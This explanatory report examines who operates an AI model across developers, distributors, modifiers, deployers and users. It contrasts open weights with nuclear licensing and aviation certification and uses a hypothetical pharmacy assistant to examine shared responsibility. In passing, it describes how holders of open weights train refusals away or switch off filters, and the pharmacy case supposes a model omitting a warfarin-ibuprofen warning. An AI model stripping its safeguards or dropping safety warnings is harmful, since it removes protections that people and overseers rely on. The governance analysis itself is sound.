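# Who is the operator of an AI model? Responsibility from developer to user, and the effect of open weights on regulation

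## Who handles an AI model between training and use?

An AI model is software that has learned from large amounts of data to write text, produce images or computer code, or make predictions. The organisation that trains a model is its developer. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish it for anyone to download. People with no connection to the developer may then store it, alter it and build it into products whose buyers have never heard of the developer. Regulation in nuclear power and aviation places duties on an operator, the party that controls a running system and whom a regulator or court can hold accountable for it. The operator of an AI model can be hard to identify, and much of the difficulty comes from how people store, copy and change models.

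### Weights and copies

Training leaves the developer with a large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released two models for download in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one has about 117 billion weights in a file of 60.8 gibibytes. The smaller one takes up 12.8 gibibytes and runs on a machine with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Weights are very expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. Training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on H100s, processors that Nvidia makes for data centres.

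The file of weights does nothing until somebody loads it onto a computer and runs it. With a hosted model, a company does this on its own servers and keeps the weights there. People use the model through a website or app, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets another firm's software send requests and receive answers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it without asking the developer.

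There are degrees of openness between and beyond these two arrangements. The scale in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) runs from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through chat applications and APIs, to downloadable weights, and finally to releases that include the training data and code and place no restriction on use. Some of the services in the middle let customers adapt the model without having a copy of it. People often call any downloadable model "open source", usually wrongly. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The weights matter most to the question of who operates a model, though, because a person who has them can run and alter the model without seeing the training data.

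Altering a model usually means fine-tuning it, or training it further on additional data. A firm might do this to make a general model better at legal drafting or taking medical notes. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than the original training. According to the download page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* (2025), that model can be fine-tuned on a single server of H100 chips, and the smaller version on consumer hardware. An eight-chip server running for a week would use 1,344 chip-hours, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI used for training.

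Hugging Face, a website that stores models for download, held more than 3 million public models in late 2026, and developers had built over 170,000 variants of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. These figures come from Hugging Face's own autumn survey, as summarised in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). The survey also found that leading open models match the scores of the best closed models two to five months later on some benchmarks. On a test of scientific work, however, one DeepSeek model scored 13%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

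### The parts of the safety layer

The phrase "safety layer" covers several measures, and they sit in different places.

Some safeguards are built into the weights. OpenAI trained its two open-weight models to refuse a wide range of requests, including those for illicit advice, and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal. It also filtered the training data, mainly to remove hazardous biological knowledge, so that the models would have less harmful information to output.

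Filters are separate programs that run alongside the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes an image generator in which a monitor checks all incoming text and images and blocks the request if they violate policy. The monitor then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Anthropic uses classifiers for similar work. According to its *Building safeguards for Claude*, these are the company's own Claude models, prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular kinds of violation.

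Account monitoring concerns a customer's conduct over time, because a single message may look harmless when the pattern across several conversations does not. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read the flagged material in context. The company may disable the account and ban the person's other accounts, and it notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. This works only if the requests pass through the company's computers and the company can connect them to an account.

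A model's refusals are part of its weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets them, along with any gaps in knowledge left by data filtering. The new holder can then train the refusals away. Account monitoring does not come with the download, and filters come only if the developer publishes them too, as Meta did with Llama Guard, a model that other firms can use to screen content. Even then, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with access to the model can trivially switch an external filter off.

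When OpenAI released its weights, its model card warned that businesses will in some contexts have to add their own safeguards to replicate the protections of the hosted service. OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would be building and maintaining the systems. Downloading the weights provides only the model, which BSA, a trade association of software companies, compares to an engine. In its comparison, the system is the car around the engine, with its steering wheel and controls (BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*).

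### From developer to user

Five kinds of party can handle a model between training and use. Their names vary, and European law defines "provider" and "deployer" in its own way, but their activities are easy enough to tell apart.

The developer chooses the training data, tests the model, and decides whether and how to release it. How much it can see and control after release depends on where the model runs. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that a company hosting its own model can update the filters, watch patterns of use, revoke a customer's access or shut the system down. But when another business builds a product on Claude through the API, that business can choose whether to pass on identifiers for its own customers, according to Anthropic's *API safeguards tools*. Anthropic may therefore see a harmful request without knowing who wrote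 it. A developer that has published its weights sees much less, and has to learn about misuse from public forums, the press and people who write in.

A distributor passes the model on without having trained it. In October 2026 the French developer Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 through a distributor, Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Such a repository decides which files to carry, what to show about their origin and what conditions to set for access. It can count downloads (Casper and colleagues report over 3 million a month for OpenAI's larger open model) and remove a model from the site, but it cannot see what people do with a model after downloading it. According to Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which records findings from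 a workshop the non-profit held with the software platform GitHub in 2024, enforcement on these sites depends on user logins, so it reaches the people who upload models better than the people who download them.

The modifier changes a released model and uses or republishes the result. It knows what it changed but usually knows little about the original training, and if it sells or publishes the new version, it may also know little about later use. It decides whether to test the model again, which matters because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The checklist in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes a warning that safety properties "do not automatically transfer to derivatives". Some modifiers weaken the refusals on purpose. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands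 of text models specifically to disable safeguards.

A deployer uses the model in a product, a service or its own business, and decides what the model can access. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, gives the example of a coding assistant. The model can generate a database command, but whether the command runs depends on the permissions somebody gave the assistant. The deployer also decides which actions need a person's approval and what the system logs. It generally receives the complaints, and it can warn, slow down or suspend a customer. It mostly can't see how the developer trained the model.

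The user comes last, writing the instructions and deciding what to do with the answer. On a hosted service, the user controls little else. A user who runs the model on their own computer is also its host, and decides which filters to use, if any.

The table sets these powers side by side. It gives the developer two rows, since publishing the weights changes its position so much.

| Party | What it decides | What it can see | What it can stop |
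|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, hosting the model | Training data, tests, release, filters, terms of use | Requests and patterns of use; sometimes not the individual behind another firm's product | A request, an account, or the whole service |
| Developer, after publishing the weights | Training data, tests, documentation, licence, what to release next | Public reports and discussion; not private use | Its own future releases; not copies that others hold |
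| Distributor | Which models to carry, what to show about their origin, conditions of access | Uploads and download counts; actual use only if it also runs the model | Downloads from its own site, and uploaders' accounts |
| Modifier | What further training to do, whether to test again, whether to republish | Its own changes; little of the original training or of later use by others | Release of its own version |
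| Deployer | Data, tools and permissions; human approval; logs; extra filters | How its product behaves and what its customers do, if it keeps logs | An action, a feature, or a customer's access |
| User | Instructions, and what to do with the output; every setting, if also the host | Own inputs and outputs | Own use |

One party can hold several of these roles. BSA gives the example of a cybersecurity company that writes AI software to monitor network traffic and runs it on its own systems, making it both developer and deployer. OpenAI is likewise both developer and deployer of ChatGPT. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home and chats with it is its modifier, host and user. According to Partnership on AI, a distributor that also lets people run models on its servers gains much the same powers as a deployer, because it can monitor use directly. The steps have no fixed order, and fine-tuning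 may happen several times or never.

Neither BSA nor Buytaert is neutral. BSA argues that each company should carry only the duties that fit its role, which would suit its members, and Buytaert is an avowed supporter of open weights. But their accounts of who can see and stop what agree with the one from the Partnership on AI workshop. Buytaert says open weights "unbundle control" by dividing the powers that a single company holds over a hosted model among several parties, who may have no dealings with one another.

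### Four copies of one model

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model, sells access to it, and also publishes the weights. Some months later, four copies are running.

Copy A runs on the developer's own servers. It refuses some requests, the developer's filters check its inputs and outputs, and the developer can close any user's account.

Copy B is the unmodified open-weight version, which a cloud company has put on its servers and rents out. The model's refusals are intact, but it has filters only if the cloud company or its customer has added them. The developer sees none of the traffic. The cloud company can monitor the traffic and cut off a customer, but it did not train the model and may know only about the weaknesses that the developer chose to document.

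A small firm downloaded copy C, fine-tuned it on documents from its own trade, and now sells it inside a product. The firm is both modifier and deployer. Its fine-tuning may have unintentionally weakened some of the model's refusals, and it will not know unless it tested for this. The firm can monitor the product and switch it off if it runs on the firm's servers, but may be able to do neither if it runs on customers' machines. Those customers are often businesses too, and they make their own decisions about what the product may read and do.

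Copy D runs on a private computer. The computer's owner has trained the refusals out of the model or downloaded a variant from which someone else had already removed them. The copy has no filter, no account and no log that anyone else can read. One person both gives the instructions and controls the machine. The developer, the repository's operators and the person who prepared the variant may never learn that this copy exists.

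Copies A and B have identical weights, and C and D differ from them only by some further training. Who operates copy A? Is the operator of copy B the cloud company that runs it, or the customer who rents it? Does the small firm operate copy C, or do the businesses that bought its product? If the operator of copy D is its owner, how would a regulator find that person?

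## Why do nuclear plants and airlines have an identifiable operator?

To identify the operator of each of the four copies described above, one has to work out who controls what. By contrast, a public authority names the operator of a nuclear power station before anyone builds the reactor, and in most countries with nuclear power the law makes that operator pay for an accident, whoever caused it. Civil aviation has no such single party and divides duties among designers, owners, airlines, mechanics and pilots, but each of these parties holds a certificate or appears in a register, and so does each aircraft.

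### The name on a site licence

In Britain, a company becomes a nuclear operator by obtaining a site licence. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a reactor without a licence for that site. Section 3 allows only a body corporate (a company or similar legal person) to hold a licence, and the holder cannot transfer it.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for applicants, *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), sets out the steps to getting a licence. A company has to show that it controls the land and will keep control of it until the clean-up is over. A power reactor may run for 60 years or more before decades of dismantling, so this can mean security of tenure for several hundred years. If the applicant belongs to a larger group, it must show that it, not its parent, will be the "controlling mind" on the site. It needs enough qualified staff, and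 a government department checks its finances and insurance. The regulator then grants a licence that names the company, the site and the installations, and attaches conditions, typically 36. These allow the regulator to stop work at a chosen point until it gives consent.

The licensed company must also understand the plant it runs. The guide requires it to have an internal "design authority" that knows the plant's design and approves every change to it. The company may buy help from the firm that designed the reactor, but its own staff must know enough to specify the work, supervise it and judge the result. A business that builds a product on somebody else's AI model rarely knows the model that well.

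The licence also covers modifications, which the licence conditions of the Office for Nuclear Regulation define as any alteration to buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases, including repairs and replacements. If another company takes over, the site needs a new licence, which the Office says can take well over a year in complicated cases. Anyone can look up the current licences in a public register. The guide's map of licensed sites in Great Britain lists about three dozen, each with its location and company.

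### One party to sue

Under two treaties, the state's designation of an operator determines who pays after a nuclear accident. The Paris Convention of 1960 covers mainly Western European countries, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to countries worldwide. The current Paris text, published in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022), defines the operator as the person the competent public authority has designated or recognised as such. The *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1963) also leaves the choice to the state. According to the official commentary on the Paris Convention, the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the authority normally designates the licence holder, and its decision binds the court even if the court thinks someone else was in control.

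Suppose that a valve made by an outside firm fails at a nuclear plant and radioactive material contaminates a farm. Under strict liability, the farmer has to prove that the incident caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. The farmer can claim only against the operator or, where national law allows it, the operator's insurer. This rule is called channelling, or exclusive liability. In most industries, the farmer could have sued the valve's maker for supplying a defective product, and an operator that had paid the farmer could have tried to recover the money from the maker. The Paris Convention bars the farmer from suing the maker, and it lets the operator recover from a supplier only if their contract expressly allows it. The operator can also pursue an individual who meant to cause the damage, but not that person's employer.

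The treaties also require the operator to hold insurance or other financial security. Since January 2022, when amendments signed in 2004 came into force, countries in the Paris Convention have had to set the operator's liability at no less than €700 million per incident, with lower minimums for low-risk installations and transport. The 1960 text had capped liability at a sum worth about $21 million in April 2026, according to *Liability for Nuclear Damage* by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. The operator is not liable if the incident results directly from war or insurrection.

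When nuclear fuel or waste moves between sites, the Paris rules keep the operator that sends it liable until another operator takes charge of it or accepts liability in a written contract. Only an operator with a direct economic interest in the material may accept liability, because companies could otherwise pass it to an operator in a country that requires little insurance. On an international journey, the carrier holds a certificate naming the liable operator and describing its cover. If somebody steals, loses or abandons the material, the last operator to have had it generally stays liable.

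The United States reached a similar result by a different method, and Abraham's *Nuclear Liability* calls it economic channelling. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a victim may in principle still bring a claim against a supplier. But the operator must buy as much liability insurance as is available on the market, and it bears the cost of compensation even when the supplier was at fault. Claims above the insured amount go to a fund to which the American nuclear industry contributes. An American supplier might therefore have to defend itself in court, unlike a supplier covered by the treaties, but it would not expect to pay compensation.

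Naming an operator does not guarantee that it can pay for the damage. By late 2025, people evacuated after the 2011 Fukushima accident had received over ¥11 trillion in compensation through a special corporation set up by the Japanese state, according to the World Nuclear Association. In 2011, Japan required an operator to have financial security of ¥120 billion, about a ninetieth of that amount, according to a comparison of national laws in *Exceptional Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (Luhaibi, Bentria and colleagues, 2026). The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, blames much of the cost on the government's decision to keep people away for years, but the operator's cover fell far short either way. The paper lists insolvency, war, natural catastrophe and inadequate insurance as situations in which exclusive liability breaks down and victims have to turn to the state.

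### Why suppliers wanted channelling

Until 1954 the American government and military ran every nuclear facility in the country, and the government was liable for accidents. When private companies were allowed to own reactors, suppliers, designers and contractors risked being liable alongside the owner under ordinary law. According to Abraham's history, this risk discouraged investment. American suppliers also hoped to sell reactors in Western Europe and did not want to face claims there. A 1959 report by Harvard Law School and the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, turned the American insurance arrangement into a legal principle. It argued that a supplier loses control of its goods on delivery and should stop being liable for them then. No other industry at the time exempted suppliers from liability in this way.

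Many firms contribute to a nuclear reactor, and ordinary law would have let victims of an accident sue several of them. Governments chose to make one company liable, partly because the others refused to take part without such a rule.

The official commentary gives two justifications. If every supplier needed its own cover, the firms would tie up scarce insurance by each insuring the same risk, with no benefit to victims. Claimants would also face long disputes about who was at fault. The foreword to *International Expert Group on Nuclear Liability (INLEX)*, a 2024 volume from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, states that suppliers, investors, lenders and insurers will stay out of nuclear projects unless the law deals with their potential liability. The same volume reports that three quarters of the world's operating civil power reactors fall under at least one of the treaties.

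One objection to this arrangement is that a supplier nobody can sue has less reason to be careful. Ameye (2010), in *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator*, calls it an "oddity" and asks whether designers and builders should still escape liability for their own mistakes now that the industry has matured. The Harvard report had already argued that an operator bearing all the liability would buy only from suppliers with the best reputations for safety and would keep its own standards high. The World Nuclear Association adds that an operator is involved in building its plant for four or five years, so it knows the plant far better than a motorist knows a new car.

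This reply is reasonable about the operator's knowledge, which licensing requires. It is weaker about the operator's choice of supplier, because few firms sell reactors. Contracts can partly make up for this. *Third Party Nuclear Liability* (Thomas and Heffron, 2012) explains that an operator may negotiate a right to recover money from a negligent supplier, and that the two may cap the amount, for example at the value of the contract. Thomas was a lawyer for AMEC, a supplier that helped fund the work, and the paper's main criticism is that suppliers remain too exposed to liability. India took the opposite view and changed its law so that suppliers could be liable for proven negligence. According to the World Nuclear Association, a further Indian act in 2025 moved the country closer to the international rules. Serious accidents are too rare to show whether exempt suppliers take less care.

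### The papers of one airliner

Aviation law allows claims against more than one company. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, victims' families sued Boeing, which had designed and built both aircraft but did not fly them. Safety duties are divided too. Suppose an American manufacturer builds an airliner, a leasing company buys it and an American airline flies it. Most of the relevant rules are in the Federal Aviation Regulations, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues.

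Under Part 21 of those regulations, the manufacturer submits its drawings, specifications and test results, and the FAA issues a type certificate if the design meets the standards. The manufacturer must report certain failures and defects to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred, even after it has sold the aircraft and other companies are flying it. Each finished aircraft also gets its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

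Registration ties the aircraft to a country and an owner. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, an aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it. It can be validly registered in only one state at a time, and it must display its registration marks on international flights. The American register links these marks to the maker's serial number and a named owner. In this example the owner is the leasing company, which may not employ any pilots.

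The airline needs its own certificate under Part 119, with operations specifications that list the registration mark and serial number of each aircraft it may use. Part 1 defines operational control as authority over "initiating, conducting or terminating a flight", and Part 121 makes the airline responsible for it. Within the airline, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground are jointly responsible for planning the flight and releasing it. The airline remains primarily responsible for an aircraft's airworthiness even when an outside workshop maintains it.

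Some years later the airline wants to add a roof antenna so that passengers can use the internet. If the change is major and the firm designing it does not hold the aircraft's type certificate, the firm must obtain a supplemental type certificate by showing that the altered aircraft still meets the standards. The airline needs that firm's written permission to use the certificate. Mechanics record the installation, and an authorised person approves the aircraft's return to service.

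When an aircraft has a dangerous fault that is likely to exist in others of the same design, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, which is binding for every aircraft it lists. Under Part 39, anyone who operates a listed aircraft without complying breaks the rule again on each flight. The directive applies even if someone has modified the part of the aircraft it covers. If the modification interferes with the prescribed repair, the owner or operator must ask the FAA to approve another method.

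Directives can cover software as well as hardware. Authorities around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, when nearly 400 were in service. In November 2020 the FAA issued a directive requiring new flight-control software, among other changes, before American operators could return the aircraft to service. Hundreds of aircraft had copies of the old software, but each aircraft had a serial number and a known operator, so the FAA knew whom to instruct and its inspectors could check the work.

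### What inspectors can count and examine

These systems depend as much on physical facts as on how the laws are written. The table compares a reactor, an airliner and a model that anyone can download.

| | Power reactor | Airliner | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many exist | Few, at known sites | Tens of thousands, each with a serial number | Nobody knows how many copies exist |
| Making another one | Years of construction | A factory and its suppliers | Copying a file |
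| What it needs to run | Scarce fuel from licensed plants | Airports, crew, parts and maintenance | A suitable computer and electricity |
| How an outsider can find it | By looking at the site | By its marks, flight records and visits to airports | Only if the holder reveals it or offers it to others |
| How a change comes to light | Inspection of the plant against its records | Inspection of the aircraft against its records | Tests by somebody who has access to the copy |

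The contrast is sharpest when somebody makes a change without permission. If a workshop fits an unapproved antenna to the airliner, the aircraft no longer matches any approved design, and the airline may not lawfully fly it in that state. An inspector who finds the antenna but no record of it knows that something is wrong. Even if nobody notices for months, the workshop has altered only one aircraft. Others of the same type are as safe as before, and anyone who wants the same antenna on another aircraft has to buy and install one.

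Suppose somebody downloads a model and trains away its refusals. No law requires a logbook for that copy, so an inspector could compare it only with the original. Software can compute a short fingerprint from each file, and an altered file will almost certainly have a different one. But a different fingerprint shows only that the weights have changed, which could come from a harmless adjustment for legal drafting. To find out whether the refusals are gone, somebody has to run the model and test it. An inspector must first learn that the copy exists and get access to the computer it is on. Meanwhile, the person who changed the model can publish it, and strangers can use it without retraining anything themselves.

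An airworthiness directive for AI models would work no better. A regulator could describe a dangerous flaw in a model and order every holder to correct it, but it would have no list of holders to send the order to and could not tell who had complied.

### When the operator is hard to find

Certificates make both industries look more orderly than they are. In aviation, the trouble usually comes from aircraft leases. In a dry lease the customer takes the aircraft and finds its own crew, and in a wet lease at least one crew member comes with it. A charter company that wants to avoid the stricter rules for commercial carriers can present a charter as a dry lease. The passenger is then the operator on paper, perhaps without realising it, while the company chooses the pilot and runs the flight.

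Under FAA rules, a contract alone does not determine who operates an aircraft. The FAA's definition of "operate" covers anyone who uses an aircraft, causes its use or authorises it, whether or not they have legal control as owner or lessee. Many leases of large aircraft must name and be signed by the person responsible for operational control, and a copy must go to the FAA. When an airline enters into a wet lease, the FAA decides which party has operational control and amends the operating papers to match.

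People still get around the system, and an entry in a register can conceal the person who gives the orders. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office found that the FAA generally relied on applicants to vouch for their own eligibility to register an aircraft, and did not verify key information. In January 2019 a small Piper aircraft crashed in the English Channel, killing its pilot and the footballer Emiliano Sala. It was on the American register in the name of a trustee company, which held it for somebody else. A third person had arranged the flight and engaged the pilot, who had no commercial licence. In 2021 a jury in Cardiff convicted the organiser of endangering the safety of an aircraft. Investigators nevertheless had a wreck, a registration mark and a known pilot to start from.

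The nuclear system has a larger gap, because its special liability rules cover only part of the radioactive material in use. Hospitals, factories and laboratories hold many radioactive sources, but the Paris and Vienna conventions both exclude finished radioisotopes of this kind once they are outside a nuclear installation. According to the Paris commentary, such sources offer "little possibility of catastrophe", and ordinary insurance and law can deal with them.

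In the Brazilian city of Goiânia, a private radiotherapy clinic moved to new premises around the end of 1985 and left behind a treatment machine containing caesium-137. It did not notify the licensing authority, although its licence required it to. In September 1987 two men took the source from the partly demolished building, and it ended up with a scrap dealer. People broke it open and passed around the glowing powder inside. According to the IAEA's 1988 account, four people died, and the authorities found contamination in 249 of the roughly 112,000 people they checked.

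The Goiânia accident is the closest nuclear parallel to model weights that have left their developer's control. The clinic was licensed and easy to identify afterwards, but that did not help the people who handled the powder. It had stopped looking after the machine, and the people who next had the source did not know what it was. Model weights would be harder to recover, however. Caesium gives off radiation, so teams with detectors could search the city for it and remove what they found, but a copy of a model emits nothing to detect. There was also only one source, while a model can be copied, and deleting one copy does not affect the others.

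### Is AI's fragmentation without precedent?

Aviation and nuclear power also involve many parties, so the number of parties does not explain why they have an identifiable operator. An airliner has a designer, an owner, an airline, workshops, people who design alterations, and a crew, which is at least as many as the five kinds of party that can handle an AI model. Aviation regulators have overseen these parties for decades without making one of them responsible for everything. Nuclear power has one answerable party because governments created one.

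*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, nuclear power and the institutions around them. Several propose controlling advanced computer chips much as governments control uranium, since both are physical and come from few suppliers. One of these, by Sastry and colleagues, concedes that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls. Other differences that recur in the literature are that software is hard to monitor and that private companies have led AI development, whereas governments led the early nuclear programmes.

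Hatz does not reject the comparison, because a policy that worked for reactors but would fail for AI can still be instructive if one understands why it would fail. Site licences, for example, work for reactors because nobody can run one in secret and the company has to apply before construction starts. A government could license large data centres in the same way, but it could not easily license a model file that thousands of people already have.

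Open-source software is the most familiar of the closer precedents for open weights. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that programmers had built into a vast number of products. Its maintainers soon published a repair, but they had no list of the systems that contained Log4j and could not install the repair on other people's machines. In 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. As with open weights, the maintainers could not recall what they had published. Open weights differ in that someone who has deliberately removed a model's refusals does not want them back, whereas most people running Log4j wanted the repair once they heard of it.

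Printable gun files resemble model weights more closely, because nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them. In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published plans for a plastic pistol called the Liberator. The State Department demanded their removal within days, but by then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies stayed online elsewhere. But someone still has to print and load the gun, and police can seize it or prosecute the person who has it. A model can do some kinds of harm, such as writing fraudulent messages, without anybody making a physical object.

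Tampering with vehicle emission controls is the closest parallel to removing an AI model's safeguards, and it casts doubt on the value of registration. Some owners of diesel pickup trucks buy software that lets the engine run with its pollution controls disabled or removed, usually for more power or cheaper upkeep. The US Clean Air Act forbids disabling these controls. It also forbids making or selling parts whose main effect is to defeat them, so enforcement can concentrate on the businesses that supply the parts and software. Even so, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that owners had removed the controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups over about a decade, around 15% of those originally fitted with them. Every road vehicle has an identification number, and nearly all of these trucks would have had a registered owner, but they were not regularly inspected and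 their owners did not want to keep the controls.

Nuclear and civil aviation regulators have not had to deal with a working product that anyone can copy perfectly at almost no cost, alter in private and pass on to strangers, with no list of the copies. Models whose weights are in circulation present this problem far more than models that stay on a company's servers. Each part of the problem has a precedent in other fields, but those involving the gun files and the pickup trucks are not encouraging, because authorities were better at identifying the people who published files or sold equipment than at reaching everyone who used them.

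## Why is responsibility hard to place even when the developer hosts the model?

Responsibility for copy A becomes harder to place when another business sells it inside a product. Otherwise, copy A seems the simplest of the four, because it runs on the developer's own servers and the developer can close any account. Suppose a software firm with a dozen employees uses copy A to build an assistant that answers questions about medicines, and a pharmacy chain puts the assistant on its website. A customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The reply is yes, with no warning that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The customer takes the ibuprofen and ends up in hospital.

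The parties in this case are easy to identify, because the developer has the software firm's account details and the firm has a contract with the pharmacies. Nobody has tampered with a safeguard, but it is still hard to decide who should be held responsible for the injury.

### Cause, knowledge and prevention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: the person helped to cause the outcome, could have known what might result, and was free to act differently. For a company, the third condition mostly depends on whether it could have prevented the harm.

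Several parties helped cause the bleeding. The developer trained a model that tends to drop warnings when its instructions call for short answers. The software firm told it to be brief because customers preferred that. The pharmacy chain supplied an out-of-date leaflet for the assistant to consult. If any one of them had acted differently, the customer might have seen the warning.

Their knowledge was divided differently. The developer may have noticed the dropped warnings in testing, but it has never heard of the pharmacy assistant. The software firm knows what instructions it wrote but not how the model tends to react to them. The pharmacists know that many of their customers take blood thinners, but may not know which company's model the website uses.

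The developer could have prevented the injury by training the model differently, the firm by passing every question about combining medicines to a pharmacist, and the pharmacy chain by refusing to launch the assistant without that step. But none of them had all the information needed to know that a precaution was necessary.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain why such information often fails to reach the business at the end of the chain. Suppliers keep some of it confidential for commercial reasons. A supplier may also be unaware that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when two companies' work is combined. For example, a model's tendency to leave out warnings may do little harm until another company uses it in a pharmacy and instructs it to be brief.

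### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or by blaming everybody collectively. Thompson thought both responses distort responsibility, and that it is better to ask what each official caused and whether that official acted knowingly and freely.

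Many excuses fail under this approach. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". The developer could say that the software firm would otherwise have used a rival's model, and the firm could say that the pharmacies would otherwise have bought a rival's assistant. Both statements may be true, but if the excuse works for one company, it works for all of them, and then nobody is responsible.

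Ignorance is a better excuse, but Thompson accepts it only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen that exact mistake, as long as mistakes of that kind were likely. By this standard, the software firm is not excused just because it had never heard of this particular weakness, since anyone who builds on a language model should know that such models make factual errors.

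Thompson concedes that a large organisation can still do more harm than its members individually deserve blame for. He proposes appointing particular people in advance to watch for faults in how the organisation works, and holding them accountable if they fail. He admits the irony that this involves more people, but their duties are more precise. A nuclear site licence works in a similar way. Within a company or government, somebody has the authority to make such an appointment, but the developer, the software firm and the pharmacy chain have no common superior, so the law or a contract would have to provide for it.

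In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, sets out the four levels at which she found the problem. No single person in a software company makes every development decision. Separate teams write different parts of a program and borrow code from outsiders. The finished program depends on other programs. It also runs on hardware that has its own faults.

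A standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation treatment machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, contributing to three deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, poor testing, a confusing display and a weak response to accident reports. The investigators Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame any one person. One of the people who ran the machine had become so used to its cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them.

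Machine learning makes responsibility even harder to place, because a company can now build on a trained model that many people helped make. The model's makers designed it for general use, while the company needs it for something specific, and this mismatch can cause harm. Cooper and colleagues describe tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can address.

### How far each company can see

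The Therac-25 came from one manufacturer, which could at least investigate its own staff. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the problem changes when the people involved work for different companies. Businesses used to buy software and run it themselves. Now they often connect their products to services that other companies run and control, and data passes between them each time somebody uses the product. They call this an algorithmic supply chain.

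The companies in a chain depend on one another unequally. The software firm may fail without the developer, but losing one small customer would hardly affect the developer. Chains also keep changing as firms add features and suppliers alter or withdraw services. A few of the largest providers appear in many chains because they work in many markets and at several stages, from data centres to finished products. In one of the paper's examples, a company sold universities exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition. If such a system failed to recognise a student's face, the student would probably complain to the university, which did not write the software or train the model.

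Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those businesses deal with, but little beyond that. This undermines risk assessment, which AI regulation commonly requires. A proper assessment needs to cover both how the developer made the model and where others will use it, and often no single company knows enough about both. According to a review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, the Cobbe paper overturns the assumption behind most proposed rules that some party has the power to control the system.

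The paper makes a conceptual argument without new data, so it cannot show how often these gaps lead to harm. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) later provided evidence on the size of the network. The study began with 36 large model providers and used automated searches to collect more than 13,000 public documents, from November 2022 to October 2026, which revealed relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Many of these relationships are investments or partnerships, which may be irrelevant to a particular injury. The map also omits private deals that no public document mentions, and the contract between the software firm and the pharmacies may well be one of them.

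Poor records make it easier to shift blame. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another part of the chain. *No One to Blame* (2026) distinguishes between responsibility diluted within one organisation and responsibility spread across several. The pharmacy case could involve both, since the developer's own staff may also disagree about which team should have caught the missing warnings.

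### How engineers regard later uses

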